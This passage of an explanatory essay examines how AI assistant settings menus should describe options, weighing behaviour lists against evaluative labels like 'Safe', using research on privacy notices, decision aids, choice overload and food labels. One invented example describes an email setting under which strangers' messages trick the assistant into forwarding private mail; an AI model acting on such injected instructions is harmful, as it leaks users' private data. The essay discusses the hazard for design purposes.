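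Both experiments tested whether a description protects people from a chatbot they are already using. Helping people with a settings menu is easier, because they can switch to an option that behaves differently. Participants who saw either sycophancy banner were somewhat less likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions, which is the closest either experiment came to measuring a choice. If warnings don't stop flattery from influencing people, users have more reason to want a setting that reduces it and a description that helps them find that setting.

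### Better labels and decision aids

The case for fuller descriptions is stronger in some related fields. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) compared ordinary website privacy policies with three standardised formats, two of them shorter versions of a table they had modelled on nutrition labels. The 764 online participants found information faster and more accurately with the standardised formats, and enjoyed reading them more.

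Much more evidence comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for a treatment or test, with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the Cochrane network, combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants.

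| Outcome | Decision aids compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely |
| Choice that was informed and matched the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 |
| Regret about the decision | No reliable difference |

If, to take an invented figure, 30 in 100 patients would make an informed choice that matches their values without an aid, a ratio of 1.75 implies that about 52 would do so with one. This result is the most relevant to settings because it covers both knowledge and fit. It is less certain than the gain in knowledge, since it rests on 21 trials rather than 107. Patients with an aid knew much more but showed no difference in regret, which suggests that regret would be a poor way to judge a settings menu.

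The review does not show how much detail people need. It compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or none at all. An earlier update had removed 28 studies that compared detailed aids with simple ones. Part of the benefit may also come from the aids' exercises to help patients decide what they value, which a settings page would not normally include.

### Simpler notices that changed little

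In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, which they said would support the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, respondents saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of the same privacy policy. The versions ranged from one that followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to one that followed none.

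The recommended practices had little or no effect on how well people understood the privacy policy, what rights they expected to have or how willing they were to share personal information. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the clearest version told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Yet "people were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said. Those who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too, which is a strong argument against measuring satisfaction.

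Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosures fail. To reassure sceptical colleagues, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data. This makes it less likely that they chose the analysis to suit the result, though the design could still have favoured their view.

Other privacy research also suggests caution. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, 749 internet users could not reliably understand companies' practices from any of the three policy formats tested, and policies with better readability scores did not help them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) lists summary tables, shorter terms and simpler language among the techniques with mixed evidence.

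People may read a clear description closely without changing their minds. In a study also reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from privacy policies about Facebook's facial recognition or Google's automated analysis of emails. Some read vague older wording and others read explicit newer wording. Both groups were equally likely to think they had agreed to the practice, although there was evidence that they had read the text carefully. Strahilevitz's explanation is that ordinary readers, unlike lawyers, combine a policy's wording with what they already believe about companies.

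Something similar could happen with "Medicines A". A user who assumes that AI assistants never give doses might read "gives a dose about one time in five" and still expect none. But Strahilevitz and Kugler asked a legal question, about what people had authorised. Users can more easily tell from a behaviour list whether the assistant will give them a dose, and they can compare the answer with its next reply.

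### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in what people were trying to do. Kelley and colleagues gave people questions to answer from the policy, so they had a reason to look for specific facts. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to take a survey and had to get past the policy to reach the first question. A better format can make facts easier to find, which only helps people who are looking for them.

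Stakes also affect motivation. Someone deciding whether to have a joint replaced has a strong reason to study the options and often has a doctor to discuss them with. Ben-Shahar and Chilton chose a sensitive topic, so their respondents also had something to lose, but the harm was remote and many may have assumed it would not happen. Svirsky, in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, found that some people who valued their privacy still avoided finding out whether they were about to lose it. A user who likes an assistant's encouragement might similarly avoid reading that it encourages everyone.

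Patients with a decision aid could also act on what they learned, because the aid described at least two options they could choose from. Survey respondents who disliked the privacy policy could only withhold answers or leave, so they would have had little choice even if they had understood it perfectly.

Finally, the studies tested different kinds of changes. A decision aid often gave patients facts they would not otherwise have had, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton's six versions all contained the same policy. Adding information will usually improve knowledge more than rearranging it. For an AI setting, this suggests that replacing a bare name with a behaviour list should help more than rewording an existing list.

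Like a decision aid for patients, a settings menu offers real alternatives, but many users will give it no more attention than a privacy notice. A woman who manages her father's medication has a question and a good reason to care about the answer, so a list of behaviours could help her about as much as a decision aid helps a patient. Someone who clicks through the same screen to start using the assistant may learn nothing from it. An experiment that averaged results across both kinds of user could show a small effect even if the list greatly helped the people who most need it.

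Researchers could test this on the medicines setting by recruiting some people who manage a relative's medicines and some who don't, and asking which of several concrete replies they would want. Half of each group would see a one-line description of A and B, and the other half would see a full behaviour list with rates and sample responses. Everyone would choose an option and predict the assistant's replies to new questions. If the fuller version raised the share of informed choices from 40% to 55%, about 170 people would need to see each version for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting an equally large difference between the benefit to carers and the benefit to everyone else would take about four times as many people.

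## How much description will people read?

Someone with a question about one setting can manage a full description of it, but a menu has several settings. If a menu had eight settings with three options each, and every option had a 60-word behaviour list and two 80-word sample responses, the descriptions would total 5,280 words. They would take 22 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. One 12-word line per option would total 288 words and take just over a minute.

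Few people would spend 22 minutes reading a settings menu. Users also have to compare the options, which can be hard even when the text is short, and they may start ignoring the questions if the assistant keeps asking them to choose. A company can easily reduce one of these problems while making another worse. For example, replacing the long page with a series of pop-up questions would leave less to read at any one time but interrupt people more often.

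### Time to read

The best-known estimate of reading time is for privacy policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites. At 250 words a minute, the median policy took ten minutes to read. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, with low and high estimates of 181 and 304 hours. Cranor said that she did not spend that long reading them herself, according to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*.

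The total is so large mainly because people visit so many websites. The invented menu is about twice as long as the median policy, but most people use only a few AI assistants. If the assistant changed as often as GPT-4o did, rereading the whole menu after each of five updates in a year would take nearly two hours. A company could avoid most of that rereading by marking the lines each update changed.

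People who want a particular fact are also more likely to skim than to read every word. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people online one of six policies and asked five questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The policies ranged from 928 to 6,329 words, but the median time for each was between 18 and 26 minutes. Participants typically spent a third to a half of that time on the first question, while finding their way around the policy.

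Halving a menu's length may not halve the time people need if they still have to search for the right line. On the invented menu, a woman who only wants to know about medicines has to read 660 words, which takes less than three minutes, but she has to find them first. A heading such as "Medicines" would help her more than a shorter text under a heading such as "Response preferences".

### Difficulty of comparing options

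Psychologists call it "choice overload" when extra options make people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a grocery shop tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. Of the shoppers who saw 6 jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

Later experiments often failed to find the same effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large sets averaged 34. The average overload effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12. One of the experiments repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no sign of overload.

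But the effects varied widely around the average. In two of the experiments, people chose from either 6 or 30 products, and the researchers varied how many attributes each product had. Overload appeared when pencils had six attributes (an effect of 0.81) but not when they had one (−0.12). It also appeared when MP3 players had nine attributes (0.54) but not when they had four (−0.28). These experiments were small, but they are the most relevant to settings, because a behaviour list adds attributes to every option. The number of options is less of a worry, since a setting with three options has fewer than the small sets in most of the experiments.

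In *Choice overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and came to a different overall conclusion. They found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people were trying to save effort. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. The two analyses still partly agree, because Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or clear preferences benefited from having more options.

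New users of an AI assistant probably meet several of the conditions for overload. They may never have thought about how much medical detail they want, and they opened the app to ask a question, not to configure it. Hurrying them could make overload worse. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, the overload effect was 1.21 under time pressure and 0.08 without it, although each condition had only 21 people. Having to justify a choice may also increase overload. The Psychologist describes a series of experiments from 2009 in which overload rarely appeared and only the need to justify a choice made it stronger. Someone who chooses a medicines setting for her father might well have to justify it to the rest of the family.

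The experiments in the 2010 analysis used items such as chocolates, pencils and mutual funds, not software settings, so their results are only a rough guide. They suggest that a company should consider the number of differences users must keep in mind at least as carefully as the number of words. If three options each have a nine-line list, users have 27 lines to compare, and they must match them up themselves if the lists are in different orders. A table with one row for each behaviour puts the matching lines side by side. The company could also move the behaviours that are the same under every option into a single sentence below the table.

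### Fatigue from being asked repeatedly

People pay less attention to a message the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed some of its text. With a plain pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after a few. Repetition did not have this effect when people had to interact with the changed text before they could continue.

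People can also bring habits from one product to another. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of licence agreements had taught people to click through anything similar. New users may likewise click through an assistant's request to confirm eight settings.

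But people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The type and design of a warning seem to strongly affect whether people heed it.

All three studies were about security or consent. Their results probably apply to an assistant's pop-ups, because those also interrupt people who are trying to do something else. The results are less relevant to a settings page that people open themselves. Forcing people to interact with a pop-up can keep their attention, but it takes time on every appearance, so a company should do this only for changes that could do real harm if users missed them.

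### When people say they want the details

The best evidence on when users want such information comes from a survey about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 English-speaking people, most of whom used AI at least weekly. They showed participants examples of system prompts and mock-ups of where a chat app could display them.

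Most participants (68%) definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% said it depended on the situation. Some in the second group wanted to see the instructions when they asked for medical, legal or financial advice, or when the AI refused an innocent request, but not during routine use. More than half of all participants saw no personal reason against transparency. Those who did mostly said it would be too much information or impractical.

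Participants chose an average of 3.4 moments for seeing the information, most often first use (60%), system updates (55%) and whenever they opened the settings (55%). The amount of detail they preferred depended on the moment. In the settings, 47% of the choices were for the complete prompt, while at the start of a new chat, 39% were for a summary. This fits a layered description, with a short text when people are about to do something else and the full text when they have gone looking for it.

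About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions. One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI". Among those who wanted influence, 47% wanted it in the settings, 38% at first use, and 22% when the AI behaved in a particular way.

These are stated preferences, and people can ask for more text than they would read. The official Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which would take about eight minutes to read. The participants saw short examples and may not have realised how long a complete prompt can be. A system prompt also differs from a behaviour list because it contains the company's instructions to the model, and Neumann and colleagues point out that models do not always follow their instructions.

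Surveys also don't show how many people open the settings. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which most users did not change a system's defaults. OpenAI's figures for the Nerdy style and for health data don't show how many users opened a menu or compared the alternatives. A company could easily count how many people open a menu, how long they stay and whether they change anything. If few people open the menu, even an excellent description will do little for the rest, and the choice of default will matter more.

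### Ways to show less

A company has several ways to reduce what users must read. The table applies them to the invented menu, at 240 words a minute.

| What the user sees | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,280 | 22 minutes |
| Four settings instead of eight, in full | 2,640 | 11 minutes |
| A line for every option, plus one setting in full | 948 | 4 minutes |
| Only how each other option differs from the current one, in 20 words | 320 | 80 seconds |
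| Three lines about a setting when it first affects a reply | 36 at a time | 9 seconds at a time |

A layered description shows users one line about each option and lets them open the rest. The eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed liked short labels, so many people would probably welcome this. But many will read only that line, so it has to include whatever they would most regret missing. The 12-word line "Usually leaves out doses and interactions, but urges emergency help for overdoses" omits the rates and the exceptions, but it would stop a careful daughter from picking the wrong option.

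Companies that have to keep descriptions short may also be tempted to go back to evaluative words. Neumann and colleagues propose a brief "Prompt Quick Guide", with the full details in the settings. Their example lists "safety" and "accuracy" as the prompt's priorities and explains them as flagging harmful content and citing recent, verified sources. A designer who had to shorten that line would probably cut the explanations first, although they are the useful part.

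Showing only the differences from the current option saves more reading, but users need to know what the current option does, and someone who has never changed the default may not. With three options, a user on A choosing between B and C has to compare two lists of differences from A to work out how B and C differ. Users also get no reassurance about what stays the same unless the company adds a line about it.

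The assistant could instead explain a setting when it first affects a reply. After leaving out a dose, it might add, "Medicines A usually leaves out doses. You can change this in settings." This reaches people who never open the menu, at a moment when they can see why the setting matters. But if a setting lets the assistant act without asking, an explanation after it has sent an email would be too late.

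The assistant also can't easily detect when a setting has affected a reply. In the invented test of the medicines setting, 78 of 100 replies under A gave no dose, but so did 19 of 100 under B. If a notice appeared with all 78 replies, as many as 19 of the notices could wrongly attribute the missing dose to the setting. The company could avoid this by generating a second reply under B and comparing the two, but that would add cost and delay. It should also limit how often the notices appear. Users would probably tolerate one notice for each of eight settings, but repeating them after each of five updates would add 40 more in a year, and users would soon ignore them.

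Having fewer settings reduces reading, comparison and interruptions, but it takes choices away from people who need them, such as the participants in Heung and colleagues' study who wanted separate controls for different kinds of ableist speech. Usage figures alone are a poor guide to which settings to remove. Even if only one user in fifty changes the medicines setting, it may be the most important setting on the menu for that person.

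Finally, users could ask the assistant what a setting does. They could get an answer to their own question and follow it up without reading about anything else. But they have to suspect that something is missing before asking about it, and the woman who chose "Safe" had no reason to. The assistant may also give a wrong answer. Many companies instruct their models to keep the system prompt confidential, and a model can't reliably report how often it behaves in a certain way unless it has the test results. When Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) built a content filter for *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, they decided not to let a language model explain its decisions, because earlier research had found that such explanations could be inaccurate. An assistant should therefore answer from the published behaviour list and link to it.

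### Picking replies instead of reading descriptions

Users could avoid most descriptions if they picked the replies they preferred and the company worked out which option suited them. The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how well this might work. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to create a personal filter for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person tried three methods, with 15 minutes for each:

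- labelling comments "keep" or "remove", so that software could learn from the labels;
- writing rules based on keywords;
- describing the unwanted comments in a prompt to a language model.

Beforehand, everyone had sorted another 100 comments, which the researchers used to check the finished filters.

Participants found labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than prompts or rules. Labelling was easiest for people who recognised comments they disliked but couldn't define them. Prompts were easiest for those with a clear, general preference, and rules for those who wanted to avoid a particular topic or event. Participants had no clear favourite when asked which method they would use in real life.

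However, prompting produced better filters than labelling on the researchers' main measure, even though participants reviewed fewer comments when prompting (53 on average, compared with 133). That measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches with the share of its removals that are correct. Prompts scored 0.14 higher, mostly because they caught more unwanted comments. The share of all comments sorted correctly did not differ reliably between the two methods.

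Choosing among three existing options should take far fewer examples than training a filter from scratch. But an assistant's replies are usually longer than YouTube comments. Showing users five pairs of 80-word replies for each of the eight settings would give them 6,400 words to read, which is more than the full menu. So picking replies isn't necessarily quicker than reading descriptions, though it may feel easier.

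The company could also misinterpret the choices. One participant worried that if the comments they labelled all happened to mention Texas, the software would start removing comments about Texas. Similarly, a user might pick a reply because it was shorter or kinder, and find months later that the assistant had been leaving out doses. Participants also had little idea what the software had learned from their labels, so they couldn't easily correct it.

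A company could reduce these problems by showing users replies that differ in only one behaviour. After the user picks a reply, the company could name the matching option and ask them to confirm it after reading its 12-word line. The medicines setting might need only one pair, the same reply with and without the dose.

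## When does an evaluative word serve people better?

An evaluative word is quicker to read than a one-line description, and many users will never read more than a word or two about a setting. If the company has judged well, those users can follow the label and get an option that suits most people.

Evaluative words can also warn people, which neutral names can't. In an invented example, an assistant has two settings for handling incoming email. Under "Email A", it asks before acting on anything in a message. Under "Email B", it acts without asking, and in the company's tests strangers' messages tricked it into forwarding private mail in 4 of 100 attempts. The names make the choice look like a matter of taste. Most people expect a company to warn them about a danger it knows of, so without a warning, "Email B" may mislead them into thinking there is none, even though the name is accurate.

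The behaviour list could include the figure, but few users know whether 4 in 100 is alarming or about normal for an assistant. Some people read the details and still can't interpret them, which is the third argument for evaluative words and the one with the most evidence.

### Does a verdict help people use a number?

Medical experts would call a hospital's 93% survival rate for pneumonia patients only "fair", though it may sound good, because a "good" rate is 95 to 98%, according to Medical Xpress' *Picking quality health care* (2009). The example comes from research in *Bringing meaning to numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2009), which reports four experiments with 811 people in all. Participants judged or chose between fictional hospitals and health plans, using figures for cost and quality of care. Some saw only the figures, while others also saw lines that divided the quality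 scale into ranges, with labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good".

In one comparison, 54% of people who saw evaluative labels chose a higher-quality health plan, compared with 39% of those who saw only numbers. Among older adults, the shares were 54% and 35%. The labels most helped people who were less good with numbers. Their passing moods also affected their judgements of the hospitals and plans less when they saw labels.

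Other health research suggests the same. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* cites earlier work in which tables with words or stars did better than tables of numbers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical decision aids, explains that patients often don't know how to interpret an unfamiliar number, such as a 9% risk, so they tend not to use it.

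Behaviour rates could have this problem too. "Gives a dose about one time in five" needs no evaluative word, because users can decide for themselves whether they want doses. "Names 93 of 100 dangerous combinations of medicines" is harder to judge, because everyone wants that number to be high but only someone with medical training is likely to know how high it should be.

However, people who choose the higher-quality plan more often are not necessarily choosing better, since someone on a tight budget may have good reason to take the cheaper plan. Peters and colleagues put their labels on quality, and people who saw them gave less weight to cost and remembered the cost figures less well. An evaluative label about safety on an AI menu could likewise draw users' attention away from what they give up.

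When labels were present in the experiments, people's feelings about the options came to mind more readily than their thoughts, so the labels probably work at least partly through feeling. That would help explain why a label can get people to use a number they would otherwise ignore. It may also be why the label "Safe" could persuade someone who has no number at all.

In two experiments reported in *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) gave people summary tables about the likely consequences of different ways of managing the environment. Some tables labelled the uncertainty "High" or "Low", while others gave numerical ranges. People understood the general idea of uncertainty more easily with the labels, but they answered questions about a specific possible outcome better with the ranges. Some participants gave the labels so much weight that they made choices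 inconsistent with their own values. Evaluative labels for AI settings might likewise help people understand the general idea of a setting but lead some to choose one that suits them less well.

### Grades and breakdowns on food

Those experiments used imaginary choices, but Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, tested how labels affected what people actually bought. The French health authorities wanted to know which of four nutrition labels to approve. In the autumn of 2016, the researchers had 1.9 million stickers put on 1,266 products (breads, pastries, and fresh and canned prepared meals) in 40 supermarkets, ten for each label, and used another 20 supermarkets as a comparison.

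Two of the labels rated the food overall. Nutri-Score is a grade from A to E on a coloured scale, and SENS is one of four coloured symbols with advice on how often or how much to eat. The other two listed the energy, fat, sugars and salt per portion. Nutri-Repère showed the amounts with plain blue bars, so it was the closest to a pure description. Nutri-Couleurs showed the same amounts but rated each one by colouring it green, amber or red.

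Interviewers also showed shoppers three foods and asked them to rank these by nutritional quality. Before the trial, shoppers used the table on the back of the pack. During the trial, those in the labelled shops used the new labels.

| Label | Ranked all three foods correctly, before and during the trial | Purchases of the most nutritious third of products |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score (overall grade) | 56%, then 89% | Up 14% |
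| SENS (overall symbol) | 65%, then 79% | No reliable change |
| Nutri-Couleurs (coloured breakdown) | 61%, then 28% | Up 8%, on weaker evidence |
| Nutri-Repère (plain breakdown) | 61%, then 21% | No reliable change |
| No new label | 55%, then 52% | Used for comparison |

Someone who ranks three foods at random gets the order right one time in six, or 17%, so shoppers with the plain breakdown did little better than guessing. But the test favoured Nutri-Score, which makes this result weaker evidence against descriptions. The researchers took the correct order from the British Food Standards Agency's nutrition score, which Nutri-Score's designers had adapted to produce their grades, so shoppers with Nutri-Score could more or less read the answer off the packet. The British score also uses amounts per 100 grams, whereas the breakdowns gave amounts per portion, which could have put some foods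 in a different order. If the interviewers had asked which food had the least salt, only the breakdowns would have contained the answer.

The effects on purchases were small even for Nutri-Score. The 14% increase amounts to roughly one extra nutritious item for every 48 shoppers in each food category over the six weeks analysed. Purchases of the least nutritious products did not reliably change. The overall nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by 2.5%, or 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Most of the improvement came from fresh prepared meals, where the products differed most in quality.

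The effects of the four labels were on average 17 times smaller than in a comparable laboratory study. Participants in that study had chosen from the same catalogue without labels shortly before, so they probably paid unusual attention to the labels. People who take part in an experiment on a mock settings menu may also pay unusual attention to its labels.

SENS, which gives a verdict, improved people's rankings but didn't reliably increase purchases of the most nutritious food. Nutri-Score increased those purchases more than SENS did, but not reliably more than Nutri-Couleurs. The labels also differed in many ways besides giving a verdict, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which features mattered. So the trial gives good evidence that a clear grade helps people compare products on the scale the grade is based on, but weak evidence that a verdict changes what they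 do.

### Warnings that deter and warnings that attract

Age ratings on films and games are evaluative labels too, because they judge who should watch or play without describing the content. *Media ratings for violence and sex* (2003), a research review by Brad Bushman and Joanne Cantor, found that parents preferred ratings that describe the content. A later survey of 2,392 American parents, led by the psychologist Douglas Gentile, found the same, according to *Parents prefer media content ratings system to age-based ratings* (2011). Gentile attributes this preference to differences in families' values. Some parents worry mostly about violence and others about sex, as he told Iowa Public Radio's *Media Rating Systems are Flawed, Says ISU Psychologist*, and a single age can't reflect both concerns.

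Bushman and Cantor also found that restrictive labels can attract the young people they are meant to deter, which researchers call the forbidden fruit effect. In their combined analysis of experiments on television, films, games and music, high age ratings and content warnings made products less appealing to children under about 8, but more appealing to older children and young people up to about 22. The effect was almost entirely among boys and men.

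Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that the method used in earlier experiments had exaggerated this effect. Most of those experiments gave people a sentence or a paragraph about a film or game, with a label that was hard to miss. In some, the researchers printed the warning in capital letters between asterisks. Gosselt and colleagues instead showed 657 Dutch pupils the full covers of real DVDs and games, with the usual small symbols for age and content.

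The age ratings made no difference to how appealing pupils found the products. On a ten-point scale, the average rating was 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 when the symbol meant pupils were old enough and 6.01 when it meant they were too young. Even the 270 pupils most inclined to rebel and seek thrills showed no forbidden fruit effect. Symbols for violence, sex and bad language made the products slightly less appealing to children aged 9 to 11 (6.12 compared with 6.45) but had no reliable effect at ages 13 to 15, perhaps because the older pupils didn't notice them.

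The evidence on whether warning labels deter people is mixed. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, found that warning labels made game covers more desirable, but only to some participants. In an online experiment with 2,202 American adolescents, described in *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters*, fewer chose a sugary drink when a label warned of the health risks (61 to 65%) than when there was no warning (77%).

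If Gosselt and colleagues are right about the earlier experiments, a prominent warning is most likely to attract people when they have little other information. A menu that shows only the word "Unfiltered" is more like those experiments than like a DVD cover. Adding a behaviour list and sample responses could therefore make the warning less tempting as well as easier to understand, although nobody seems to have tested this on an AI menu.

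### Which AI settings could support a verdict?

Nutri-Score has two advantages over "Safe". First, its formula is published, so anyone with a food's figures can check its score. The British score behind it gives a food up to 10 points each for energy, sugars, saturated fat and sodium, then takes off up to 5 points each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. Second, most shoppers share its goal of staying healthy, and researchers have tested the score against that goal. In one study that Dubois and colleagues cite, men whose whole diet scored one point worse had a 16% higher risk of obesity.

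The food industry disagreed about how to label products. In May 2018, six multinationals, including Nestlé and Mars, backed a label that judged each nutrient separately. Nestlé and Mars withdrew their support a few months later, and Nestlé backed Nutri-Score in June 2019.

Settings that affect factual accuracy come closest to meeting both conditions. Testers can ask questions with known answers and count the errors, and hardly anyone wants more errors. But testers still have to choose how to calculate accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, option A answers 60 and gets 3 wrong, while option B answers 95 and gets 8 wrong. A has a lower error rate per answer (5% compared with 8%), but B gives more correct answers (87 compared with 57). "More accurate" could describe either option, so the company has to state which measure it used.

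A documented hazard can also justify an evaluative word. In the email example, testers can count how often a stranger's message tricks the assistant, and no user wants that to happen. "Riskier" would be a fair word for Email B if the company also said what the risk was. It would be less fair to call Email A "Safe", since testers may have missed some way of tricking the assistant under that option too. If a hazard is serious enough, the company should remove the option rather than label it.

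Political tone meets neither condition. Testers can count how often the assistant gives arguments from each side or declines to offer an opinion, but two people who accept the counts may still disagree about whether the replies are "balanced". One may think both parties deserve equal space, while the other may think equal space favours the party with the weaker evidence. No formula can settle that disagreement, and the two don't share a goal that researchers could test the replies against.

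The same person can want more or less bluntness on different days. Someone who wants harsh criticism of a business plan may not want it the week after a funeral, so "better" has no fixed meaning as a label for this setting. "Honest" is worse because it presents a choice of tone as a difference in truthfulness. Users could infer that the gentler option is less truthful, and a company shouldn't imply that unless it has measured how often each option is wrong.

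### Who should judge?

A verdict can be well founded and still come from the wrong source. A company that calls its preferred option "Safe" uses its control of the menu to steer people towards it. The company may prefer that option because it reduces harm to users, but also because it reduces lawsuits or costs less to run, and it could use the word "Safe" for any of these reasons. Gentile makes a similar complaint about film and game companies, which largely control their own ratings, and compares this to "putting the kids in charge of the candy store".

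People who want the company to give its opinion can argue that withholding it may also harm users. The company has tested both options on far more prompts than any user could. If its pharmacists believe that one option is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the menu lists only "Medicines A" and "Medicines B", the people who most need that warning won't see it. The company also still steers people when it gives no opinion, because it decides which option new accounts start on.

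The company could publish its test results and leave the verdict to users, as critics might suggest, but this works only for users who can interpret the results. The experiments by Peters and colleagues suggest that many people can't, so it would be better for somebody else to do it. Gentile would like a single rating system run by an independent committee of child development experts, parents and paediatricians, with some media representatives. The French authorities used a different independent process, in which rival teams designed the labels and outside researchers tested them under a protocol published in advance.

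Such processes are slow. The French trial took months to plan and ten weeks to run, while OpenAI updated GPT-4o about five times in a year. The company might change an option before an outside committee had finished judging it. The committee could probably set a standard instead, such as how many dangerous combinations of medicines an assistant should catch, and let the company apply it to each update.

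The two sides disagree partly because they have different settings in mind. When a setting involves a hazard, the company often knows something that users don't and would want to hear, so there is a strong case for telling them. When a setting controls bluntness or political tone, the company knows how the assistant behaves but has no special knowledge of what people ought to prefer, so calling one option "better" would add only the company's taste. Users would have more reason to believe the company's ratings if it sometimes rated its own default "poor".

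### Keeping the judgement and giving the reasons

A company can give the options neutral names and still print a judgement beside the behaviour list, along with who made it and what standard they used. One of the labels that Peters and colleagues tested was fairly close to this. It placed a word such as "fair" next to the figure and showed the range that the word covered. Stating the standard matters because people wonder about it. One patient interviewed for *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?* looked at a hospital comparison and asked what the stars meant.

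For the medicines setting, the entry might look like this, with invented figures:

> **Medicines B** usually gives adult doses and known interactions. Our pharmacists rate it "fair" for people who take several medicines because it named 93 of 100 dangerous combinations in our tests, and the pharmacists require 98 for "good". Medicines A usually leaves interactions out.

The woman who manages her father's tablets would learn from this that B can help her and that she should still check with a pharmacist. She would have learned neither from "Safe", the name of the other option. The pharmacists might also advise against B on an account a child uses, because B gives adult doses. Once the company states the standard, it can no longer call one option safe for everybody. If the menu has room for one short line, "Our pharmacists prefer B for people who take several medicines" keeps both the source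 and the condition.

A company usually has better grounds for labelling the size of a risk, as in "this is a low risk", than for labelling how good or bad the consequences are. *“R” you getting this?*, a paper on how the public understands infection figures, distinguishes these two kinds of label. Outsiders can test the claim "B misses more interactions than a pharmacist would", but whether B is bad for a user depends on what that user would do otherwise. Someone who would never ask a pharmacist may be better off with an assistant that catches 93 combinations than with one that catches hardly any.

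Parents choosing for a child also need a verdict, because they can understand a description of the content and still not know how a child of a certain age is likely to react to it. Suppose an assistant has a setting for violence in stories, and a father is choosing for his 11-year-old daughter. Stories A leaves out injuries and Stories B describes them in detail. The company could add: "Three child psychologists, whom we paid, advise A for children under 13 because they expect detailed injuries to frighten many of them. They have not studied stories written by AI." The father can see that the advice comes from experts, that the company paid them and that they are partly guessing. If his daughter already reads war novels without trouble, he can reasonably choose B. An age-based mode would have given him only the number 13, and might have bundled it with rules about romance and homework that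 he might want to set differently.

The daughter may read the menu too. In *Indonesian Adolescents' Perceptions of Front-of-Package Labels on Packaged Food and Drinks*, some older participants felt that a warning label was telling them what to do, which made them want to rebel. The paper also cites research in which a government endorsement made a label more credible to adolescents but could seem domineering. Naming the psychologists might reassure the father but irritate his daughter in a few years. The company could put the psychologists' advice on the parent's screen and show the child only the description.

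Even when people are told who made a verdict and by what standard, they may still give it more weight than it deserves, which is the risk Dieckmann and colleagues found. A company could check for this by asking people what they want from the assistant, then showing half of them the pharmacists' rating. It should look especially at people who take no medicines and have no relative to look after. The rating doesn't apply to them, so if it makes them more likely to choose B, they are probably responding to the pharmacists' approval rather than the reason for it.
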